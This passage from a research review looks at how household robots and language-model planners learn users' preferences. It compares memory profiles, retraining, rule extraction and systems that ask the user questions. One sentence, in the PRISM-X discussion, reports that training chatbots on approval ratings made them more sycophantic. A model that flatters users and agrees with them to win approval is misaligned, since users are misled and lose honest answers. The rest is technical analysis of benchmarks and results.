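All four models that were tested with the profile did better, whether a task needed one memory or two, and they gained most on routines. The prompt still included the full records, so the planner had the key fact twice, in a long log and by itself. This is good evidence for stating preferences separately, but it doesn't show that the graph is necessary, because MEMENTO didn't compare it with a plain list of the same facts.

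Updating a profile also introduces errors. The software recognised all ten reworded versions of facts it already held. But in 5 of 20 cases where a new instruction used different words for a known object or place, it created a duplicate, such as "mouse mat" alongside "mouse pad". If the user later changes a preference, the software may update only one of the two entries.

### What the simulation left out

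The simulated robot had perfect perception and error-free skills. A real robot would have failures beyond those in the table, such as misidentifying or dropping objects, as TidyBot did. Even without a guarantee that the right record would be in the prompt, GPT-4o completed 82.1 percent of the single-memory tasks. But the software searched an average of only 17 earlier tasks per home, and a robot that had worked somewhere for years would have thousands.

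GPT-4o also wrote the preferences, mostly by attaching a personal label to an existing test task, and some of them are odd. In one "cozy evening" routine, the robot had to put a candle on a chair and then move the candle to a table. The planner failed because it put the candle straight on the table, which few real users would have minded.

Kwon and colleagues also removed 31 tasks that GPT-4o had failed five times in a row, because they suspected the instructions were unclear or impossible to follow. Counting these tasks as failures would have lowered GPT-4o's single-memory score from 85 percent to about 74. No other model had its failures filtered out this way, so GPT-4o's lead over Claude 3.5 Sonnet is probably exaggerated. All six planners date from 2024, and current models are far more capable.

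### POLAR: newer models and camera images

Lee, Park and Lee (2026), in *Personalizing Embodied Multimodal Large Language Model Agents over Long-term User Interactions*, tested some newer models under harder conditions. Their planners saw the home through a camera instead of receiving perfect descriptions. The robot had to find the object the user meant and stop within two metres of it. The test covered 1,817 episodes in four realistic simulated homes.

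Lee and colleagues compared three conditions. In the first, the planner had no history of the user. In the second, it received 15 raw records of past interactions, including the right one. In the third, it used their memory system, POLAR, which stores short statements about each object, each containing one personal fact. POLAR also keeps notes from earlier searches, such as which rooms were not worth checking. The table gives the percentage of successful searches when one past interaction was enough to identify the object.

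| Model | No history | Raw history | POLAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 8.3 | 24.4 | 24.5 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 10.0 | 24.1 | 30.6 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 5.8 | 18.1 | 23.2 |

History clearly helped, but organising it made almost no difference to GPT-5 here. POLAR helped GPT-5 more when the user's preferences had changed, raising its success rate from 7.7 to 13.5 percent. Success rates were mostly low. The main exception was an older model, Qwen2.5-VL, which reached 60 percent with POLAR in a test with lookalike objects. The scores in that test are mostly round numbers, which suggests it had few cases.

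A robot can identify the right backpack and still fail to find its way to it, so these figures do not mean that GPT-5 fails to use three-quarters of the information it has about a user. Lee and colleagues also counted how often the robot reached the right type of object but the wrong example of it, which is better evidence about personalisation than the overall success rate. The robot made fewer of these errors with POLAR than with raw history.

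In one MEMENTO example, three users each say "Bring my trip to-go!", which means a backpack to one, headphones to another and a travel guide to the third. Without any history, the planner defaults to the same plan for all three, which is to search the living room because people often keep their belongings there.

### When a model overrides a learned preference

Reading individual cases can show that a planner falls back on its defaults, but not how often. Gan, Tang and Liu (2026) measured something similar in software agents in *Statistical Priors for Implicit Preferences*. For example, an agent asked to order a cappuccino has to choose between several services that could all fill the order.

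Their test has 60 software tools in ten subject areas, with six tools in each. Fifty simulated users, each with their own preferences, made 500 requests apiece. After every request, the agent learned whether it had chosen the tool that the user wanted. A small statistical program used this feedback to score the tools:

score of a tool = estimated chance that it suits this user + a bonus for uncertainty

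The bonus is large for tools with little feedback and shrinks as feedback accumulates. It makes the program occasionally try unfamiliar tools instead of settling on the first one that works.

In one version, Gan and colleagues converted these scores to percentages, put them in Qwen3-30B's prompt, and told it to prefer the highest unless the user had named a tool. They also tried raw counts, verbal grades such as "strongly preferred", and a strict rule with "no exceptions". On standard queries, which name no tool, the model chose something other than the top-rated tool 61 to 87 percent of the time, depending on the wording. Even with the strict rule, the figure was 69 percent.

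The model would have done much better by following the estimate. It was right 41 to 46 percent of the time when it followed the estimate and 12 to 17 percent when it did not, which is no better than the 17 percent or so expected from guessing randomly among six tools. Even the top-rated tool was often wrong because the simulated users varied their choices from one request to the next.

Gan and colleagues think this happens because language models don't reliably carry out a fixed rule. The model may instead have picked the tool whose name seemed to fit the request best, which would be closer to how planners in MEMENTO fall back on common sense. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

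The remedy is to choose the tool outside the language model. The model first sorts the request into a subject area, and the statistical program then picks the tool with the highest score. Finally, the model checks whether the user named a tool, and if so, that tool replaces the program's choice. Accuracy on new requests was 45.6 percent, compared with 25.9 percent when the model was given the estimates as percentages and chose the tool itself. The gap was smaller with the stronger GPT-5.2, at 47.3 percent compared with 35.0 percent.

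This works only if the request says little about what the user wants. In another experiment, Gan and colleagues rewrote the standard requests to describe the right tool without naming it. A language model with no information about the user scored 93.4 percent, while the statistical program with its override scored 62.5 percent. A robot built this way would need to respond to a request like "something I can drink from in the car", which doesn't name a particular mug.

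The approach also suits some household decisions better than others. A robot choosing between the same few mugs every morning could learn a score for each, but a playtime routine with several objects in a certain order is harder to reduce to one score. Few people would give a robot feedback on 500 requests, either. APOLLO already divides the work in a similar way, leaving only close choices to a language model.

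### Several people in one home

In a shared home, the planner also has to use the right person's preferences. *CarryOn*, the October 2026 system that makes sandwiches according to a stored profile, keeps a separate text file for each user, with facts such as diet, habits and belongings. For every request, the software puts all the files in the prompt, each under a heading for its user, and instructs the planner to apply only the facts about the person asking.

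Its developers tested this with two users who had different habits and lived in different places. A robot arm packed items such as a towel, an umbrella or a phone charger for activities like going to the gym. With both profiles stored, the planner got 16 of 18 subtasks right. In a separate condition that tested memory of a user's profile, it got 16 of 16 right. The two errors show that the planner can make mistakes when it stores two profiles, but they are too few to show that the second profile caused them.

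The separation depends on the language model following an instruction, and Gan and colleagues found that a model may not follow even a strict one. The software could prevent mix-ups by loading only the requester's file, but then the planner would not know about a housemate's allergy when someone asked it to make dinner for both of them. *CarryOn* also calls its planner through an online service, so every request sends the whole household's stored facts outside the home.

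Each file also has to stay current. *CarryOn* stores lasting preferences but not temporary wishes. If Bob says that he takes his charger everywhere and has to leave by five today, it stores only the charger habit. A new preference replaces the old one, so a vegetarian who starts eating ham should get a different sandwich next time. After such changes, the planner got 20 of 24 subtasks right.

*PersONAL* (Ziliotto, Akkara and colleagues, 2025) contains over 2,000 test episodes in which a robot must find objects that belong to named people, set in more than 30 realistic simulated homes. Each person owns one object in the easiest episodes, while in the hardest, people own several objects and share some of them, such as a fireplace that belongs to both Brycen and Roman. The navigation methods tested did much worse than humans did.

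The robot in these episodes receives a written description of who owns what, so it doesn't have to remember this from earlier conversations. Knowing the owners also doesn't settle what to do when they disagree, for instance about a shared cupboard. Neither *PersONAL* nor the tests of *CarryOn* cover such disagreements.

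## LLM-Personalize: retraining the planner on a household's preferences

A language model can overlook a preference in its prompt, as MEMENTO's planners often did. Retraining can instead change the model's default plan by adjusting its weights, the learned numbers that determine its output, so the prompt no longer has to mention the preference. In *LLM-Personalize*, Han, McInroe and colleagues (2024) retrained GPT-3.5 Turbo as the planner for a simulated tidying robot. The planner improved a lot, but it learned preferences from the pooled judgements of hundreds of people, not from one household.

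### Planning with a partial map

The robot starts in a house with five to ten objects to check, about three to seven of which are in the wrong place. Nobody tells it which ones. It has 1,000 time steps to explore, find the misplaced objects and put them where they belong.

As the robot moves around, the software builds a scene graph, a map that links each room to its receptacles and each receptacle to the objects on it. At first the graph contains only the rooms. The simulator labels whatever comes into view, and the software adds it to the graph.

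For each plan, the software gives the language model a text description of the graph, the task, the available skills and two worked examples. The model returns a sequence of skills, such as "go to pan 1, pick up pan 1". The robot carries out only the first ten, because long plans tended to get worse towards the end. The software then updates the graph and prompts the model for another plan. Replanning helps because the right place for an object may be in a room that the robot hasn't visited yet.

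### Imitation, then self-training

In the first stage, imitation learning, the model trains on example plans from a program that Han and colleagues wrote. The program, which has access to the correct placements, visits every room, then moves one misplaced object at a time to a correct place.

The original model often gave incomplete object names, which the robot couldn't act on. Imitating the examples largely fixed this, as well as teaching the model preferences. Plans that move a single object are also easy to score, whereas a plan that moves three might be partly right.

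In the second stage, reinforced self-training, the model generates its own plans and trains on the successful ones:

```
model = fine_tune(GPT-3.5 Turbo, example plans)
repeat 2 times:
    kept = []
    for each of 20 training tasks, 5 times:
        while time remains:
            prompt = instructions + scene graph
            plan = model(prompt)
            carry out plan; update scene graph
            if score(plan) > 0:
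                add (prompt, plan) to kept
    model = fine_tune(model, kept)
```

A plan scores +1 if it puts an object in a correct place, −1 if it removes an object from a correct place, and 0 otherwise. The model trains only on plans that scored +1, which makes it more likely to produce similar plans.

This has a drawback for anyone with unusual habits, because the model can't learn from a placement it never tries. If it puts a mug beside the kettle in only 2 percent of attempts, five attempts have about a 10 percent chance of including that placement. The example plans therefore have to cover the habits that differ most from the default.

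### What the training achieved

Han and colleagues evaluated the planner with a success rate:

success rate = (objects correct at the end − objects correct at the start) / objects misplaced at the start

In one test, two objects were correctly placed at the start and five were misplaced. At the end, six were correctly placed, so the success rate was (6 − 2)/5, or 80 percent. The rate is negative if fewer objects are correctly placed at the end than at the start.

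The experiments covered four simulated homes, called scenes, with a separately trained planner for each. The table gives the average success rate across the scenes, in percent. All the planners used GPT-3.5 Turbo.

| Planner | Training tasks | Test tasks |
|---|---|---|
| SayCan | −2.2 | −4.7 |
| SayPlan, which revises plans that fail a check | −6.0 | −8.0 |
| LLM-Planner, the starting point for LLM-Personalize | −11.7 | −11.9 |
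| LLM-Personalize after imitation | 8.6 | 20.1 |
| After one round of self-training | 23.5 | 24.8 |
| After two rounds | 26.7 | 29.6 |

Han and colleagues report a gain of more than 30 percent over existing planners. This must mean percentage points, because a ratio makes no sense when the baseline scores are negative. On the test tasks, the gain is 34 points over SayCan and almost 42 over LLM-Planner. All three baselines scored below 0, the score a robot would get for standing still, and they often moved objects that were already in the right place.

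On the test tasks, imitation accounts for 32 points of the gain over LLM-Planner and self-training for almost 10. On the training tasks, the split is much more even, at about 20 and 18 points. Self-training had an advantage there because it used those tasks, but imitation used neither set and the planner still scored 8.6 percent on one and 20.1 percent on the other after that stage. With only five test tasks per scene, the test results depend a lot on which tasks are chosen.

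Self-training didn't help in every scene. In Scene 4, the test score fell from 25.7 to 10.2 percent after the first round and recovered only to 20.4 percent, while the training score kept rising. This looks like overfitting, in which a model learns details of its training tasks that don't apply to other tasks.

### Whose preferences the robot learned

The correct answers come from *Housekeep* (2022), a benchmark designed to test common sense about tidying. Kant, Ramachandran and colleagues showed 372 online workers an object, such as a salt shaker, and a type of room, such as a kitchen. The workers sorted the room's receptacles into those where the object belongs in a tidy house, those where it might lie before someone tidies up, and those where it would rarely be. Ten people judged each combination of 268 kinds of object and 17 types of room.

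A receptacle counts as correct if more than half of these people put it in the tidy group. An object can therefore have several correct places, and the robot gets full credit for any of them.

Kant and colleagues measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 when everyone agrees and 0 when people agree no more often than they would by chance. Agreement was fair to moderate for about 90 percent of the data, which usually means a kappa between 0.2 and 0.6. They calculated this after keeping the eight most consistent answers out of every ten, so agreement among all ten was probably lower. People agreed more about tools and stationery than about fruit, medicines and packaged food.

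Even a robot that made no mistakes would not satisfy everybody, because when every object was in a correct place, only about 65 percent of the workers, on average, agreed with each placement. That is close to the 0.6 assumed in the earlier example with ten objects, although here people could accept several places for the same object.

The workers were told that the study aimed to capture the diversity of people's preferences, but a majority vote removes most of that diversity. LLM-Personalize therefore learned what most people accept rather than one user's reward function. Han and colleagues present their method as a way to fit a planner to a household, but their experiments don't test this.

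The paper's transfer results support this reading. A planner trained only in Scene 4 scored 42.4 percent on the test tasks in Scene 3, almost the same as the 43.3 percent for a planner trained in Scene 3. The gap was wider for another pair of scenes, at 17.0 versus 29.6 percent, but training in the other scene still helped. If each scene had represented a household with its own habits, training in one should have been much less useful in another.

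It would also be hard to recover individual households from Housekeep, because each worker judged on average only about 120 of the 4,556 combinations of object and room.

### How much a real home would have to supply

The method doesn't require pooled judgements, so one person could provide all the scores, but it would take considerable work. For each scene, self-training used two rounds of five attempts at each of 20 tasks, or 200 tidying sessions. With three to seven misplaced objects per session, that means finding places for 600 to 1,400 objects. At one session a day, the training would take more than six months.

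The simulator scored every plan automatically by looking up the household's preferences. In a real home, the robot could watch which objects people move back, but an object that stays put is weak evidence that its owner likes it there, because the owner may not have noticed the change yet.

The household would also have to supply the example plans for imitation, and the program that wrote them needed a list of correct placements. A family with such a list could give it to an ordinary program without retraining anything, so training would be worthwhile mainly for objects missing from the list. The test tasks used new random selections of objects, so they don't cleanly test how the planner handles objects it has never seen.

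### Keeping a preference in weights or in a prompt

None of the baselines received information about correct placements, so the results show that this information helps, but not that training the model on it works better than putting it in the prompt. A fairer comparison would have included an unmodified planner prompted with the same examples, or with rules summarised from them as in TidyBot.

The best direct comparison comes from chatbots. Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM-X*, invited back 530 people who had rated chatbot answers two years earlier. Each person talked to four versions of Llama, an open-weight model, without knowing which was which. One was unmodified, and another had a description of the person in its prompt. The third was trained on everybody's ratings, and the fourth was trained on the same ratings but also learned a short numerical code for each person.

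People chose the first answer from the individually trained model 31.8 percent of the time, compared with 28.5 percent for the model trained on pooled ratings, 22.0 percent for the unmodified model and 17.7 percent for the one with the personal prompt. On a 100-point scale, the individually trained model scored less than 1.5 points above the pooled one. Most of the benefit of training therefore came from learning what people like in general, which may well be true of LLM-Personalize too.

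The prompted model's poor result had a lot to do with its shorter answers, and a robot's plan doesn't gain a similar advantage from being longer. Training also made the chatbots more sycophantic, or inclined to flatter and agree. A tidying robot has little opportunity to flatter, but the result shows that training on approval can change behaviour that nobody intended to change.

Researchers can test whether a model has learned about a particular person by comparing it with one trained on somebody else's history. Geyko, Mosbach and Brinkmann (2026), in *Fine-Tuning a 3B-Parameter LLM on a Smartphone*, did this for a model that predicts how users tag films. For each user, they trained an adapter, a small set of weights added to a shared model that stays fixed. Training on the user's own history raised accuracy by 12.7 points, compared with 1.2 points for another user's history. This is good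 evidence that the adapters learned about individual users. LLM-Personalize has no equivalent test.

The gain depended heavily on how much data the user had. Users with fewer than 100 records gained 0 to 4 points on average, while the eight users with more records gained 17. On two news tasks with long histories, the adapters added less than one point.

Computing power is now less of an obstacle than data. Geyko and colleagues trained the film adapters on an iPhone 17 Pro in a median of three minutes each, and the user's data never left the phone. Training on a history of 405 longer records, from a different task, took under two hours and about half a battery charge. A prompt needs no training, but the model has to process its text with every request. In PRISM-X, the longer type of personal prompt was 581 tokens (words or parts of words) long, compared with 10 for the learned code.

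Users can check or change a preference more easily when it is written in a prompt, because anyone can read "mugs go beside the kettle" and delete it. They can't find the same preference among millions of weights, and removing an adapter removes everything it has learned about that person. The small model in Collin and Ayub's APOLLO is just as hard to read as those weights.

Retraining can also damage other abilities. *From Retrieval to Weights* (2026) cites evidence that continued training on a narrow set of texts, without general material mixed in, can make a model worse at following instructions. Common low-rank adapters disturb the original model less than full retraining, but they learn less from new material. Han and colleagues evaluated their planner only on tidying, so its performance on other requests, such as cooking, is unknown.

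A household can also lose preferences stored in a model's weights if the company hosting the model shuts it down. OpenAI's *Deprecations* page set October 23, 2026 as the shutdown date for retrained versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, the model Han and colleagues used. From January 6, 2027, OpenAI will also stop existing customers from starting new retraining jobs on its self-service platform. Households could avoid both problems by running an open-weight model on their own hardware. They would still have to retrain whenever they switched to a better model, whereas a written list of preferences can be added to the new model's prompt.

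### CLIPR: rules that work with more than one model

In *Learning Transferable Latent User Preferences for Human-Aligned Decision Making*, Hyk and Saisubramanian (2026) studied how well preferences carry over once they are written down. Their system, CLIPR, is designed to uncover latent preferences, which the user has but hasn't stated, in a short conversation and write them down as rules.

CLIPR starts with about ten example requests and the possible responses to each, without the right answers. A language model looks for differences between the responses that might matter, such as whether a drink is hot or cold, and asks the user about them. After at most ten exchanges, it writes a numbered list of rules, such as always serving drinks cold and avoiding caffeine after lunch. These rules go into the prompt for every decision.

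The software also monitors how often its choices are right. If accuracy falls unusually far below its past average, the model can ask another question and propose a change to the rules. The software accepts the change only if the new rules do at least as well as the old ones on decisions made since the last update. When a simulated user deliberately gave misleading answers, this check rejected 25 of 33 proposed changes.

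Hyk and Saisubramanian tested CLIPR on three sets of multiple-choice decisions. The first used ambiguous kitchen requests from AmbiK, and the second used object placements from Housekeep. In the third, a robot had to fetch items for a user with strict rankings, such as Coke first, then Pepsi, then Sprite. The table shows the percentage of choices that matched the user's preferences, averaged over four models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5.

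| Method | Kitchen requests | Housekeep | Fetching items |
|---|---|---|---|
| No information about the user | 50.3 | 28.0 | 30.8 |
| TidyBot's summaries of labelled examples | 75.3 | 35.5 | 31.0 |
| GATE, which asks questions and keeps the transcript | 64.0 | 33.8 | 60.3 |
| CIPHER, which learns from corrections | 72.8 | 44.4 | 57.7 |
| CLIPR | 83.3 | 47.8 | 67.1 |

The comparison with GATE suggests that rules are more useful than a raw transcript, much as summaries were for TidyBot. CLIPR's lead over CIPHER on Housekeep is small compared with the differences between models.

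"Transferable" here means that one model can use rules another model learned, and that the rules can apply to new situations. It does not mean that one user's preferences help with another's. Many rules worked about as well with a different model, and some worked better, but results varied between models and tasks.

None of the three datasets records one person's choices across all the tasks, so Hyk and Saisubramanian invented a consistent user for each dataset for these tests. Their Housekeep user prefers whichever type of receptacle the workers accepted most often for each object, which is again a pooled preference. CLIPR had to pick that receptacle from eight options, several of which might be acceptable to most people, so its 47.8 percent isn't comparable with LLM-Personalize's success rate.

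CLIPR reduces the initial work of teaching the system from labelled examples or hundreds of scored sessions to about ten answers, but it doesn't clearly reduce the total data needed. Hyk and Saisubramanian report up to 96 percent fewer calls to a language model than CIPHER, which saves computation. Their method relies on the user to accept or correct every decision after it is carried out, and in the simulated tests the software supplied this feedback from the answer key. It also assumes that preferences stay the same, so it isn't designed for the changes of mind that *CarryOn* handles.

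They also ran a study with 30 people aged 18 to 30, who answered up to five questions about kitchen preferences. CLIPR then made the right choice in 84.0 percent of familiar kinds of situation, compared with 69.5 percent for GATE and 61.4 percent for CIPHER. In unfamiliar situations it scored 87.3 percent, barely ahead of GATE's 85.3. Participants found that CLIPR took less effort than the other two, and 29 of the 30 agreed that its rules represented their preferences accurately. However, the scenarios came with labelled answers and all the methods used a fixed preference profile, so the accuracy figures may be a poor measure of how well CLIPR would learn a person's own habits at home.

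## APRICOT: asking questions to find out what the user prefers

APRICOT, a system that puts groceries in a fridge, calculates which question would narrow down the user's preference the most, whereas CLIPR lets a language model decide what to ask. Wang, Chin and colleagues (2024) designed APRICOT for robots that learn from demonstrations, because watching someone put away a few things rarely shows exactly what they want. If a user puts apples on the left of the top shelf, they might want fruit on the top shelf, on the left, or beside the juice already there. In simulation, APRICOT identified the right preference in 58 of 100 cases, asking roughly two questions per case.

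### From two demonstrations to five candidates

The user puts away groceries twice while a camera records the fridge before and after. Vision-language models find and label the objects, and the software lists which ones are on each side of each shelf. GPT-4 looks for patterns in these lists and proposes several candidate preferences, each a short paragraph with a rule for every category of food. A rule can specify an exact place, a general area, or only which items belong together. It can also include an exception, such as keeping cheese apart from other dairy products, or depend on how full a shelf is.

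In the experiments, APRICOT used five candidates. Four came from this step, and the fifth was a direct summary of the demonstrations, much like TidyBot's. Each started with a probability of 1/5.

APRICOT then writes a plan for each candidate, using the groceries that now need a place. A language model scores every plan against every candidate by the share of objects that would end up where the candidate requires. If one plan suits all the candidates, it doesn't matter which of them is right. The software checks this by calculating each plan's expected loss:

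expected loss of plan p = Σ P(θ) × (the highest score of any plan under θ − the score of p under θ)

Here θ is a candidate preference, P(θ) is its probability, and the sum covers all candidates. The expression resembles the loss L_u defined earlier, but it is averaged over the candidates because the robot doesn't know R_u.

APRICOT stops asking once some plan has an expected loss of 0.07 or less. Suppose there are six objects, and a plan is perfect under four of the five candidates but misplaces two objects under the fifth. Its expected loss is 1/5 × 2/6, or about 0.067, so the robot goes ahead. If the plan misplaced three objects, the expected loss would be 0.10 and the robot would ask a question. Wang and colleagues chose the threshold by trial, whereas KnowNo, another system, uses a statistical rule to decide when to ask.

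### Choosing the question

For every pair of candidate preferences, a language model writes two yes-or-no questions about how they differ, 20 in all. Another model predicts the answers by role-playing a user with each preference in turn. This gives P(o | q, θ), the probability that a user with preference θ gives answer o to question q.

Once the real user answers, APRICOT updates the probability of each candidate with Bayes' rule:

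P(θ | q, o) = P(o | q, θ) × P(θ) / Σ P(o | q, θ′) × P(θ′)

The sum runs over all candidates θ′ and makes the new probabilities add up to one. A candidate gains probability if it predicted the user's answer better than the others did on average.

To compare questions before asking them, APRICOT measures its uncertainty as entropy, H = −Σ P(θ) log₂ P(θ), in bits. The best question is the one with the highest expected information gain, which is the current entropy minus the average entropy after the answer:

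gain(q) = H(now) − [P(yes) × H(after yes) + P(no) × H(after no)]

For example, suppose the user put apples on the left of the top shelf during the demonstration, and the robot now has to place a melon. Four candidates are equally likely. Melons may belong with the apples at the top left, or large fruit may have its own place at the top right, bottom left or bottom right. The entropy is log₂ 4, or 2 bits.

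- "Should the melon go on the top shelf?" splits the candidates two and two. Either answer leaves two equally likely candidates and 1 bit of uncertainty, so the gain is 1 bit.
- "Should the melon go with the apples?" splits them one and three. A yes has probability 1/4 and leaves no uncertainty. A no has probability 3/4 and leaves log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits. The average is 1.19 bits, so the gain is 0.81.

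The question about the apples could settle the matter at once, but it usually won't. No yes-or-no question can yield more than 1 bit.

Less reliable answers provide less information. If a yes to the top-shelf question has probability 0.9 under the two top-shelf candidates and 0.1 under the others, a yes raises the probability of each top-shelf candidate from 0.25 to 0.45 and lowers that of each other candidate to 0.05. The expected information gain is then only about 0.53 bits.

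APRICOT does almost all its computing before it asks the first question. With 2024 models, this stage took about 140 language model calls and almost ten minutes. After that, APRICOT could choose each question in a few milliseconds.

### Preferences that don't fit in the fridge

A plan can follow the user's preference and still be physically impossible. In one scenario, the language model's plan put a pineapple and a red pepper on the left of the bottom shelf, where there was room for only one of them. APRICOT's planner tries exact positions for each object in a 3D model of the fridge and checks for collisions. If an object has no free position, the software identifies it to the language model, which revises the plan, with up to four attempts. In this case, the model moved the pepper to the right of the top shelf, which the preference also allowed.

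The robot plans again after every object, in case the user has changed something. In a demonstration, someone filled the left of the middle shelf with vegetables while the robot was working, so it put the pepper on the left of the bottom shelf instead.

These cases worked out well because another acceptable place was free. When no acceptable place is free, the robot needs to know the user's second choice, but most of the candidate preferences describe only what is acceptable. The planner has no step for asking the user what to give up. Wang and colleagues also acknowledge that their planner can't guarantee plans that meet every physical constraint.

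### How often APRICOT was right

The simulated test used a two-dimensional fridge, and a language model played the user. Each of the 100 cases had two demonstrations, four objects already in the fridge and six to put away. A preference counted as identified only if the resulting plan put everything where the true preference required.

| Method | Preference identified | Questions per case |
|---|---|---|
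| Direct summary of the demonstrations | 35% | 0 |
| A language model runs the whole conversation | 39% | about 7.7 |
| APRICOT's candidates, but a language model picks the questions and the winner | 43% | about 4 |
| APRICOT | 58% | 2.15 |

The last two methods started from the same candidates, so the 15-point gap is good evidence that calculating probabilities works better than leaving the choice to a language model. In one case, the language model misread a plain "no" and chose the wrong candidate, but it was a 2024 model, and current ones are much less likely to make that mistake.

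The 58 percent reflects a strict standard, since one misplaced object among the six counted as a failure. Wang and colleagues traced the cause of all 42 failures. In 11, none of the five candidates matched the true preference. In nine, the simulated user answered wrongly about its own preference, and in six, APRICOT mispredicted how a user would answer. Another eight came from disagreements about categories, such as whether a tomato is a fruit. The rest were mistakes in scoring plans or interpreting the demonstrations.

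A real person would probably make fewer mistakes about their own fridge than the simulated user did, which suggests that 58 percent is too pessimistic. But the test preferences were neat rules generated by a program, and real ones may be harder to put into words. When Wang and colleagues lowered the threshold so that APRICOT asked more questions, it became less accurate on preferences with exceptions or conditions, possibly because the simulated user gave wrong answers.

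APRICOT was also tested on a real robot in nine scenarios, again with randomly generated preferences. It identified the preference in five of the nine, asking an average of one question. In at least two of the failures, it asked no questions.

In the scenarios with the most crowded fridges, the planner found a collision-free place for 96 percent of objects and followed the preference for 89 percent, so at least 85 percent met both requirements. But this test scored plans against the preference APRICOT had inferred, so a plan could score well even if that preference was wrong.

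### When the true preference is not on the list

Bayes' rule can only move probability between the candidates on the list. Suppose the user in the melon example wants large fruit on the left of the middle shelf, which is not on the list. The robot asks whether the melon should go on the top shelf, and the user says no, which leaves the two bottom-shelf candidates. The robot then asks whether it should go on the left, and the user says yes. The robot is now certain that the melon belongs at the bottom left, and neither of the user's truthful answers gave any sign of a mistake.

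If all the candidates agree on the same wrong plan, APRICOT doesn't ask a question, because its expected loss is zero. This may explain the real-robot failures in which it asked no questions. Wang and colleagues prove a limit on how much worse APRICOT's chosen plan can be than the best plan, but the proof assumes that one candidate is equivalent to the true preference.

The problem is older than language model planners. *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (2018) describes a person who pushes a robot away because it is too close. If the robot's possible objectives don't include distance from people, it interprets the push as evidence for some other objective. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (2020) points out that such methods look for the correct hypothesis without checking whether the robot has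 one. In the 2018 paper's remedy, the robot learns less from a correction that none of its hypotheses explains well. That wouldn't have helped with the melon, because the wrong candidate explained both answers perfectly. An open question such as "Where do you want the melon?" would have helped.

Another remedy is to let the list change. *Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (Ma, Qu and colleagues, 2025) presents GOOD, which uses a language model to add and remove candidate goals after each exchange. If a user asks for cake ingredients, then mentions that the cake is for twelve people and can't contain dairy, GOOD can add these goals as they come up, so nobody has to list them in advance.

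A flexible list doesn't guarantee good guesses. *Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues, 2025) tested GOOD in 967 simulated cooking sessions, and its leading guess about the dish was right 57 percent of the time. The paper's own system, BALI, combines what the person says with their observed actions. BALI asked an average of 1.94 questions per session and was right 75 to 79 percent of the time, depending on the language model.

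### PARAssist: learning from what people ask for help with

A request such as "help me with the laundry" leaves open which tasks the robot should do. In *PARAssist* (August 2026), Aliasghari and Nejat try to resolve such requests without demonstrations. Their robot watches which tasks the user does alone and which they hand over. Someone with a bad shoulder, for example, may fold clothes on a table but ask the robot to fetch things from high shelves.

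A vision-language model rates each task on 15 demands, including reaching overhead, bending down, grip strength and memory. From the past week's tasks, a simple statistical model learns which demands make this user ask for help. When an ambiguous request arrives, the vision-language model proposes ten possible ways to help and rates how relevant each is to what the user has been doing. PARAssist then ranks them:

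overall score = relevance to the situation × likelihood that this user wants help with such a task

In a made-up example, loading the washer might score 0.9 for relevance and 0.3 for the user's likely wishes, for a product of 0.27. Fetching a shirt from on top of the dryer might score 0.6 and 0.8, for a product of 0.48, so the robot would offer to fetch the shirt. The user makes the final choice from the best suggestions. SayCan also multiplied two scores, but neither depended on the user.

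Aliasghari and Nejat tested this with videos of three users who made the same laundry request. For the user who had previously asked for help with reaching high, the most common suggestion was to fetch a piece of clothing from on top of the dryer. For the user who had asked for help with bending, it was to pick up a sock from the floor, and for the user who had asked for help with heavy lifting, it was to bring the detergent. At least one of the top two suggestions suited both the user and the task in 9 out of 10 trials for the first user and in all 10 for each of the other two.

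Without the score for the user's likely wishes, neither of the top two suggestions involved the right kind of help in 7 of 10 reaching trials and 6 of 10 lifting trials. This is good evidence that the score matters, though the three users had unusually clear patterns. Real people may do a task themselves because they enjoy it, or because they don't know the robot can do it.

PARAssist was also slow. Generating suggestions took about 56 to 76 seconds on average, long enough that many people would already have picked up the sock. A setting with less reasoning cut this to 20 to 24 seconds, but the number of successful trials fell to 8, 10 and 7. The system needs a camera on the user for much of the day, and it sends some of the images to OpenAI's GPT-5.4. In a further demonstration on a real robot, members of the research group played a university receptionist and visitors. No study has yet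 tested the system with independent users.

### The cost of asking and the cost of guessing

Suppose a question would settle where a jar goes. Asking is worthwhile if

probability that the guess is wrong × cost of a wrong guess > cost of asking

If the robot guesses wrong 40 percent of the time and the user needs 20 seconds to move the jar back, guessing takes up 8 seconds of the user's time on average. A question that takes 10 seconds isn't worth asking for one jar, but it soon becomes worthwhile if the robot would otherwise repeat the mistake every week. If the robot can learn from the user moving the jar, though, the correction provides the same information, and the user only has to make it when the guess was wrong. Relying on corrections doesn't work when the user can't undo the mistake, for example if the robot leaves ice cream in the fridge overnight.

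Information gain doesn't measure how much an answer would affect the plan. A question about cheese could yield a full bit even if there is no cheese to put away, while a question that yields 0.81 bits might prevent a mistake. APRICOT considers the effect on the plan when deciding whether to stop asking, but not when choosing which question to ask.

*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) bases both decisions on the expected benefit to the task. Its system, REVOIR, simulates possible answers and asks only if the expected improvement to the task outweighs the burden of the question. In simulated cooking tasks, REVOIR satisfied 56 percent of new users' preferences, compared with 44 percent for a model trained to ask questions, while asking about a fifth as many questions. It also scored about six points higher than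 a planner that always asked. These results relied on examples of other users' preferences in the prompt. Without them, REVOIR satisfied about 50 percent.

In a separate test on ambiguous factual questions, when users could correct a wrong answer, REVOIR asked fewer questions and needed less clarification overall, while the other methods needed more. A robot can also choose actions partly to learn about the user, as in Coloring Between the Lines.

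All these calculations need a figure for the burden of asking, which depends on more than the number of questions. *Real-Time Service Robot Replanning via Simple Button Interaction for Improved Task Success* (2026) cites an experiment in which people working at a computer made more errors and felt more anxious when interruptions came in the middle of a task instead of at a natural break. BALI roughly accounts for this by setting the burden high just after a question and lowering it over time. Terashima, Yano and Tamukoh (2026), in *Adaptive Question Generation for Ambiguous Robot Instructions Based on Information Gain*, also consider how easy a question is to answer, since a confusing one may get a wrong answer.

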